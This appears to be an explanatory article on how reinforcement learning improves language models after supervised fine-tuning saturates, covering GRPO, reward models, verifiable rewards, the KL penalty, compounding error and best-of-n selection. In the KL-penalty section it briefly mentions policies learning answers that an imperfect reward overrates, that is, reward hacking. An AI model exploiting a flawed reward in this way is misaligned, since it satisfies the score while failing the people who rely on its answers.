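# Why reinforcement learning can improve a language model after supervised fine-tuning saturates, and how far the base model limits it

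## How language models are pre-trained, fine-tuned and trained by reinforcement

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in stages, starting with pre-training on a very large body of text. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model produces its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

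RL often improves a model after more SFT has stopped helping. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much of the improvement was already latent in the pre-trained model. Both questions depend on how each kind of training changes the model's probabilities.

### Pre-training and the model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text.

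A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives his name and the dates of his presidency, then stops. The pre-trained model could already produce the fact, and the further training changed how it responds.

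In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this definition directly. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the usual translation, in which each token is an action and the situation is the text so far. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the policy π_θ gives the whole answer the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

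where y_{<t} stands for the answer's tokens before position t. Since the score normally arrives only when the answer is complete, it is often simpler to treat the whole answer as one action. One complete answer sampled during training is a rollout.

The base model is the model from which RL starts. It has usually only been pre-trained, but some experiments start from a model that has already gone through SFT. This difference matters when assessing what RL added.

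### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the next-token objective of pre-training and changes the data. Each training example is a prompt x with a demonstration y*, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstration's tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}).$$

A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training minimises the sum of these losses, so the least likely tokens influence it most. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token in the demonstrations a probability of 1.

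Either people or another model can write the demonstrations. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million examples, mostly generated by models such as GPT-4o.

The SFT loss does not measure the quality of an answer. It weights every token equally, so the token on which a proof depends counts as much as the comma after it, and it has no term that penalizes bad answers. If a demonstration is mediocre, SFT raises the probability of a mediocre answer.

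### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL step starts with a prompt and no demonstration. The current policy generates several answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number (the reward), and an update to the weights makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The aim is to maximise the average reward of the policy's own answers,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

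It is not obvious how to improve J by gradient ascent, because the reward may come from a procedure that has no derivative, such as running a program to see whether it works. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to J, it gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-b(x).$$

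This formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so sampling answers and scoring them is enough to estimate the gradient. The baseline b(x) can be any number that does not depend on the sampled answer. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1 and the extra term therefore averages to zero. A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline, A, is called the advantage.

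The term ∇log π gives the direction to move the weights to make an answer more probable. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. SFT uses the same term. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts both methods into one formula that multiplies this term by a coefficient. In SFT, the answers come from the demonstration set and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the policy generates the answers, and the coefficient depends on the score and can be negative.

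Training is on-policy when it uses samples from the current model and off-policy when it uses a fixed dataset, whether people, another model or an earlier copy of the same model wrote the data. In practice, even on-policy samples come from a slightly older policy, because the network changes while it works through a batch, and the training formulas include a correction for the mismatch. The Tülu 3 team generated answers and updated the model in parallel to save time, so they always trained on the second most recent batch.

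### The group-relative advantage

A natural baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, uses exactly this. It samples a group of G answers and sets the advantage of answer i to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the final price of an 80-dollar jacket after a 25% discount and then a 10% sales tax, which is 66 dollars. The policy samples four answers, and each receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. One answer is correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

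| Sampled answer | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 dollars | correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 68 dollars | took 15% off in one step | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 60 dollars | left out the tax | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 88 dollars | left out the discount | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the other three. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare result moves the weights more than a common one. In the basic version, every token gets the advantage of its whole answer. The 60-dollar solution computed the discount correctly, but the update lowers the probability of those tokens along with the rest.

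If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A group whose rewards are all the same contributes nothing to the gradient, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. If the policy solves a hard question only once in a thousand attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 answers, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would contain no correct answer. With a right-or-wrong check, those groups would have no effect on the weights through the reward.

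*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward. GRPO drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy, but keeps PPO's clipping rule. This rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, on one batch of samples.

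### Where the reward comes from

The algorithm does not determine the source of the reward, and the choice of source matters at least as much. For a request such as "write a story about a wise frog" no program can test whether the result is good. People can still say which of two stories they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a score by fitting a reward model r_φ, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. If people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss for that pair is

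$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 to 88%.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded many pairs of answers for training the reward model. The RL stage then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. These scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, because the reward model approximates the contractors' choices, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

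Some tasks allow an automatic check, such as running unit tests on code. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for RL that uses such a check instead of a reward model. It used roughly 30,000 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final result and compared it with the known one. The rest were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer zero.

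An automatic check is hard to game on what it checks, but it covers nothing else. If it checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out earns full reward. The subject matter does not determine the kind of reward. For example, the DeepSeek researchers trained on mathematics with a learned reward model, whose own training data came from checking answers.

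### The KL penalty

A policy trained to maximise an imperfect score tends to learn answers that the score overrates. To limit this, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood when RL began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To estimate it, one samples answers from the current policy and averages the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. An answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, to the average.

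A coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. A smaller β lets the policy move further to increase reward. The exact optimum of this penalised objective is a reweighted version of the reference model, which matters later in the argument about what RL can add.

Drift can do harm even when the reward is an exact check. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, runs that moved further from the starting model typically had lower average scores across the full set of evaluations, though there was an exception. Many recent RLVR projects still leave the penalty out. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO set β to zero, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained without the penalty. Results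 about the penalised objective therefore do not automatically apply to every model trained with RLVR.

### Two claims about what reinforcement learning can do

*DeepSeekMath* reports an early result that both sides of the dispute can cite. The researchers applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, using questions from the same SFT data and no new demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. But when the researchers sampled many answers per question, they found that RL had not raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Instead, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often. They concluded that RL seemed to raise the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, rather than strengthen its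 fundamental capabilities.

The first claim to test is that ranking a model's samples can improve it beyond its demonstrations. The model's answers to one prompt vary in quality, and some may be better than any demonstration. If the scoring procedure reliably scores those answers higher, training can make them typical, even if nobody could write them.

The opposing claim is that RL cannot supply what the base model lacks. The gradient is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so an answer the policy almost never produces almost never contributes to it. The reward is also only a number, which can mark an answer as wrong but does not contain the missing fact or a better method. Lambert describes a related view, the elicitation theory of post-training, in which the base model determines most of the final model's potential and later training draws it out. He expects the theory to hold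 for light training recipes but doubts that it fits frontier models, whose developers now use far more computation for RL.

The two claims are compatible because demonstrations show only a small part of what a pre-trained model can produce. A model could perform much better than its demonstrations without producing anything its base model never produced. It may also learn answers that were never sampled during training, because all answers depend on the same weights, and an update on the sampled answers changes the probabilities of unsampled ones too.

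## Where supervised fine-tuning stops improving a model

SFT has saturated when more training on the available demonstrations no longer improves the quality of the model's answers. Quality is the average score, given by people or an automatic check, of answers to prompts outside the training set; it is not measured by the SFT loss. Saturation is relative to a particular set of demonstrations and a particular test, so a model that has saturated on one set may still improve when trained on another.

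Supervised fine-tuning can keep changing a model after its average score levels off, because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. When the length of the supervision was extended from 12K to 16K, the number of successes went from 111 to 110. But of the 34 tasks that at least one of the models solved, results improved on 11 and got worse on 13.

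### Imitating good and poor answers alike

Let p_D be the distribution of answers that the demonstrators would write. The expected SFT loss on a prompt x splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_D)+\mathrm{KL}(p_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

H(p_D), the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, measures how varied those answers are, and training cannot change it. The KL term is zero only when the model gives every answer the same probability as the demonstrators do. If 30% of their answers are excellent, a model that imitates them perfectly gives excellent answers 30% of the time. More demonstrations from the same people help the model match the same mixture of answers more accurately.

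*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a result close to this. OpenAI's contractors gave the top score of 7 out of 7 to 23% of the human-written summaries in a Reddit dataset, and to 20% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on that dataset. The comparison is not an exact test, because the researchers always took the model's most probable token instead of sampling from its full distribution.

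In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess game transcripts and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, therefore overstates the limit when it claims that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues sampled at low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest moves. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest are spread across many weaker ones, an exact imitator finds it 40% of the time, but a low-temperature one finds it almost always. This fails when the most common move is mediocre.

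Real models also imitate imperfectly. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the pre-trained model Olmo3-7B only on maths solutions that ended in a wrong answer. A perfect imitator would get everything wrong, but this model scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on correct solutions. The model trained on wrong solutions seems to have learned how to work through problems from the demonstrations and relied on its pre-training for much of the mathematics.

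### When the loss and the quality disagree

Because the SFT loss weights every token equally, it can fall while the answers get worse. For example, a summary might contain a number and a word with several good synonyms. If training raises the probability of the demonstrator's synonym from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of the correct number from 0.9 to 0.6, their combined loss falls by 0.18, even though the model now gets the number wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%.

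The loss can also rise while the answers improve. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, reports that the SFT models overfit on validation loss (the loss on held-out demonstrations) after one epoch, or one pass over the data. More epochs still raised both the reward model's score and the contractors' preference ratings. The researchers trained for 16 epochs and chose the final SFT models by the reward model's score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. One plausible explanation is that repetition makes a model very confident in one phrasing, so a held-out demonstration with a different phrasing incurs a large loss even if the model's own phrasing is just as good.

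Kopiczko and colleagues found the same pattern with long worked solutions. Every run had 51,200 training updates, each on one example, so runs with more epochs used fewer distinct examples. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over two years of AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
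| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The gains stopped at about the time the models could predict nearly every token of their training data, and validation loss rose throughout. Part of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Unfinished solutions score nothing, and Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

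### Compounding error

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstrator's earlier tokens. When it answers a prompt, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. If the demonstrations contain no such mistakes, the model has had no training in how to continue after one. Imitation learning researchers call this kind of copying behaviour cloning, and the resulting problem error compounding.

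The simplest calculation treats an answer as H steps with a probability ε of a mistake at each. If mistakes are independent and the model never corrects one, the chance of a flawless answer is (1 − ε)^H. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for the number of steps at which a model still succeeds half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε). A 1% error rate gives 69 steps and a 0.1% error rate gives 693.

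This decline affects any policy with a constant error rate, however it was trained. A policy trained by imitation is particularly weak after it makes a mistake. The next table gives the expected number of bad steps in two extreme cases, again with a 1% error rate.

| Steps in the answer | Chance of no mistake | Bad steps if the model recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
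| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5 | 402 |

As the number of steps rises from 10 to 100, the number of bad steps grows tenfold with recovery and about seventyfold without it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a general bound by Ross and Bagnell, in which the imitator's shortfall from the expert is at most on the order of min(H, εH²). It also proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. Whether the bound is quadratic depends on the reward, though. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the bound as R × H × ε, where R is the largest total reward. If every step earns up to one point, R equals H and the bound is quadratic. If the only reward is one point for a correct answer, R is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to length.

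Language models do become less accurate after their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by these errors. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it did not compare SFT with RL, so it does not show that SFT alone causes the problem.

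Errors also compound across the steps of real problems. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) splits an AIME geometry problem into four sub-questions. LIMO-32B, a model fine-tuned on a small set of solutions, answered them correctly 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. The product of these rates is about 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts.

Demonstrations that include mistakes and repairs can reduce the problem. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* reports that successes in which the model detected and repaired an error rose from 27 to 42 as the supervision length increased from 4K to 16K. But a fixed dataset can only contain the mistakes its demonstrators made, and a different model will make different ones.

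### When demonstrations run out

SFT also stops helping when nobody can supply more useful demonstrations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, notes that collecting expert demonstrations by hand is laborious, costly and difficult to scale. Developers often have a stronger model write them instead, but that model can demonstrate only what it can do itself. If the developers keep only correct solutions, the hardest problems drop out of the training data.

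Fine-tuning on more solutions brings diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on between 50 and 20,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also included in the comparison two public models that had been fine-tuned from the same model on about 114,000 and one million solutions. Accuracy on the hard AIME problems rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size and levelled off near 65%. Models that used RL or external tools scored higher. This is weak evidence for RL itself, because the developers of the RL model, QwQ-32B, had not disclosed how much data they used.

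### Better demonstrations raise the ceiling

A model that has stopped improving on one set of demonstrations may still improve a lot on another. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions to the same pool of maths problems from two teachers, Qwen3-0.6B and the larger Qwen3-8B. They measured the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts. With 6,400 updates, the best result was almost the same for both teachers, at 54.0% and 55.0%. With 25,600 updates, the best result fell to 49.5% for the small teacher and rose to 66.6% for the large one.

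Performance had levelled off with the small teacher's solutions, but SFT on better data could raise it much further. However, each run started from the base model, so the experiment does not show that a model already trained to saturation on poor data would recover fully on good data. *LIMA* (2023) similarly reports that more varied prompts and better answers improved a fine-tuned model, while adding more examples of the same kind might not.

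RL can exhaust its data too. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained an agent by RL on 363 tasks. A second and third pass over the same tasks brought no improvement and eventually made the agent worse, which the paper suggests was due to overfitting. Anyone who claims that RL succeeds where SFT has saturated therefore needs to specify which demonstrations SFT used and whether better ones were available.

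### When a high SFT score misleads

Developers commonly start RL from the SFT model with the best test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this works, using over a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, and the pre-trained Qwen3-4B-base, varying the SFT data and the number of epochs. They then applied GRPO with an automatic check of the final answer and measured average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

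For the Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Extra epochs were one reason. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT raised Qwen3's score substantially, but additional SFT made its result after RL worse. Short demonstrations had a similar effect. The model learned them quickly because they were close to what it already wrote, but it did worse after RL than models trained on randomly chosen examples. In one Llama comparison, training on varied data without repetition gave a score 5% lower than training on repeated data after SFT, but 5.94% higher after RL.

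Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples worked better than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

The effect of RL depends on how a model's correct answers are spread over the questions, which average accuracy doesn't show. For example, two models could both get 25% of attempts right, but model A always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B solves every question a quarter of the time. Under GRPO, each group of model A's answers to a question is either all right or all wrong, so the reward provides no gradient. Most of model B's groups contain both right and wrong answers if the groups are reasonably large. The two models also differ in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 64, it is 25% for A and nearly 100% for B.

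Kang and colleagues therefore tried pass@64 as a predictor of the result after RL, along with the loss on held-out demonstrations. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order of the models was exactly right.

| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama, varied SFT schedule | Mistral, varied SFT schedule | Llama, varied SFT data | Mistral, varied SFT data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
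| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss was a poor predictor of the quality of InstructGPT's answers after SFT, but here it was a good predictor of how much a model could still gain from RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe is consistent with this finding, since it started RL from models fine-tuned for only two epochs, with some pre-training text mixed in, rather than from the 16-epoch SFT models.

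The *Quagmires* experiments covered only mathematics and GRPO, and each prediction test used 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. Qwen3 is missing from the table because most of its SFT variants had similar scores after RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that pass@k did not always rank different SFT methods correctly. Like *Quagmires*, it also found that ordinary accuracy before RL can be misleading. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method with the best score before RL gave the worst result after it.

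Experiments outside mathematics show that SFT before RL can go on too long. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to detect security flaws in code, and RL from the fifth SFT epoch ended with a score 9.1% lower than RL from the third. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training collapsed in the 1-epoch and 16-epoch runs, even though the 16-epoch model had higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one. Large differences after SFT can also disappear during RL. *PRIOR* (2026) trained three SFT models to answer questions about images using tools. They began RL at 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% and finished at 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%.

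Skipping SFT before reinforcement learning can leave a model much less accurate than doing SFT on corrupted examples first. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO. But GRPO alone reached only 35.0%, while GRPO after SFT on just eight corrupted examples reached 69.3%. Those examples taught the model little more than the format of an answer.

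## How sampling and ranking can go beyond the demonstrations

The argument that RL can make a model's typical answer better than its demonstrations has four premises:

1. A model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality.
2. Some of these answers are better than the demonstrations.
3. A verifier, meaning any procedure that judges an answer without having to produce one, can tell which they are.
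4. Training moves probability towards the answers the verifier prefers.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives three similar conditions for a model to improve by judging its own answers: the answers vary in quality, the judgements help distinguish better answers from worse ones, and the update faithfully reproduces the selected answers. A weak model can meet these conditions and improve a great deal without producing any answer better than the demonstrations.

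### Better answers among the samples

If a program always picks the model's most probable token, it gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so there is nothing to rank. Random sampling produces different answers, but ranking them helps only if they differ in quality, which paraphrases of the same wrong solution do not.

A short calculation supports the second premise. Suppose a model imitates its demonstrators perfectly, so that its answers and theirs come from the same distribution. If the model writes 16 answers and a demonstrator writes one, each of the 17 is equally likely to be the best. Without ties, the best of the model's 16 therefore beats the demonstrator's answer 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the best of n samples can beat one more sample from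 the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Ties lower the figure, for example when the model always gets an easy question right.

The demonstrators could have done equally well by writing 16 drafts each and submitting the best one. Selecting the best draft therefore goes beyond the demonstrations in the modest sense that it beats a single attempt, but the calculation does not show that a model can write something no demonstrator could have written in any number of drafts.

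### The gain and the cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose the verifier measures quality exactly, and the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution. Let z be an answer's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The best of n answers lies below z only if all n do, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the best answer, and averaging z over that density gives the expected gain:

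$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{best}}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the normal density. For n = 16, numerical integration gives about 1.77. If the answers average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 16 averages about 68. Even a model that is one standard deviation worse than its demonstrators would, after selection, average 0.77 standard deviations better than they do, provided its answers are as varied as theirs.

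Selection also increases the policy's KL divergence from the original model. Let u be the share of the model's answers that are worse than a given answer. If there are no ties and each individual answer is rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

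because the last integral equals −1/n. For n = 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, each with a probability of one half. However large n is, selection can at most make the right answer certain. That doubles its probability, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

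*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound under weaker assumptions. It also shows that if rewards under the original model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no training method can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL). The table gives the values for several n, with gains in standard deviations.

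| Samples (n) | Average gain of the best | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Largest gain any policy could get at that KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 3.02 |

Best-of-16 therefore achieves over 90% of the gain possible at its distance from the original model, so a better algorithm could add little at that distance. Every gain in the table is a multiple of σ, so starting with a model whose answers vary more in quality could increase the gain a lot. Gains could also be larger if exceptionally good answers are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

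### Tasks where judging is easier than answering

These gains are calculated for a perfect verifier. If the verifier's scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the best-of-16 gain falls by half, to 0.88, although the policy moves just as far.

The generation-verification gap is the property of a task that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. Song and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Let π be the policy, π_V the policy after a verifier V has filtered its answers, and Q the average true quality. Then

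$$\text{gap}(\pi,V)=Q(\pi_V)-Q(\pi).$$

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the gap is positive if a verifier that picks one of n sampled answers is right more often than a single sample. The paper found a positive gap on three test sets with a verifier that simply picks the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the solution. But this works only when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

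Sudoku is a standard example of a task where answers are easier to check than to find. Filling in the grid takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Trivia is different because a person who does not know the year a treaty was signed will not recognise the right year in a list either.

Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 base models, which had only been pre-trained, on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles and trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each model answered and then judged its own answers.

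| Model size (parameters) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | +0.04 | 13.87% | +0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 | 29.09% | +0.79 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | +16.99 | 41.45% | +0.28 |

Filtering the largest model's answers nearly tripled its Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%. Filtering barely improved its trivia accuracy, even though the model could correctly answer over 40% of the questions.

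The smaller models had no gap on Sudoku because they could not reliably check a grid, which a few lines of code can do without error. Using such a program to pick the best of 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model would solve up to 29% of the puzzles, if the model's 2.09% success rate were the same on each. Similarly, the lack of a gap on trivia applies only to a model judging from its own memory, since a verifier with an answer key or a search engine can mark the answers.

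Rewriting an answer in another form can also make it easier to check than to produce. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most unsolved mathematics problems lack this gap, because they ask for a proof of a general statement and experts must check the proof by hand. But once somebody has stated the problem correctly in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a program can check every step of a proposed proof.

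Writing a proof in Lean makes the answer much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain.

### Training on the winners and repeating

Best-of-n improves the selected answer but leaves the model unchanged. The fourth premise requires training to build the improvement into the weights, either by RL or by rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on those of the model's own samples that pass a check. Song and colleagues relate the result to the gap by

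$$Q(\pi_{\text{new}})-Q(\pi)\;\ge\;\text{gap}(\pi,V)-\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the most by which the trained model's quality can differ from that of the selected answers. They note that ε is often small in practice.

A trained model can also improve by more than the gap. When the researchers trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on a selection of the models' own solutions to GSM8K word problems, accuracy rose more than selection alone could explain. The extra gain came from the first round of training, which fixed cases where the models had reached the right number but not presented it in the required form.

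The result after several rounds depends on how varied the model's answers remain. The next table continues the best-of-16 example under three assumptions and gives the average quality in standard deviations above the original mean.

| Rounds of training | Variety stays the same | The model copies the winners exactly | Variety halves each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
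| 2 | 3.53 | 2.83 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 5.30 | 3.63 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 7.06 | 4.29 | 3.31 |

If the answers vary as widely around the new mean as they did around the old one, each round raises the mean by another 1.77. After four rounds, the original model would equal or beat the average answer about once in a trillion samples. For this to happen, training on the winners has to generalise, so that the model writes new answers, some of them better than any winner so far.

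If the model only learns to reproduce the distribution of winners, no new answers appear. The best of 16 winners, each the best of 16 samples, is the best of 256 original samples. Four rounds are therefore equivalent to picking the best of 65,536 samples from the original model, although each round draws only 16 per prompt. This is still useful because nobody would draw that many samples for every prompt. The gains in the table continue because a normal distribution has no maximum, but a real model's gains would stop at its best answer.

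If variety halves each round, so does the gain. The total approaches 3.53 standard deviations and never passes it.

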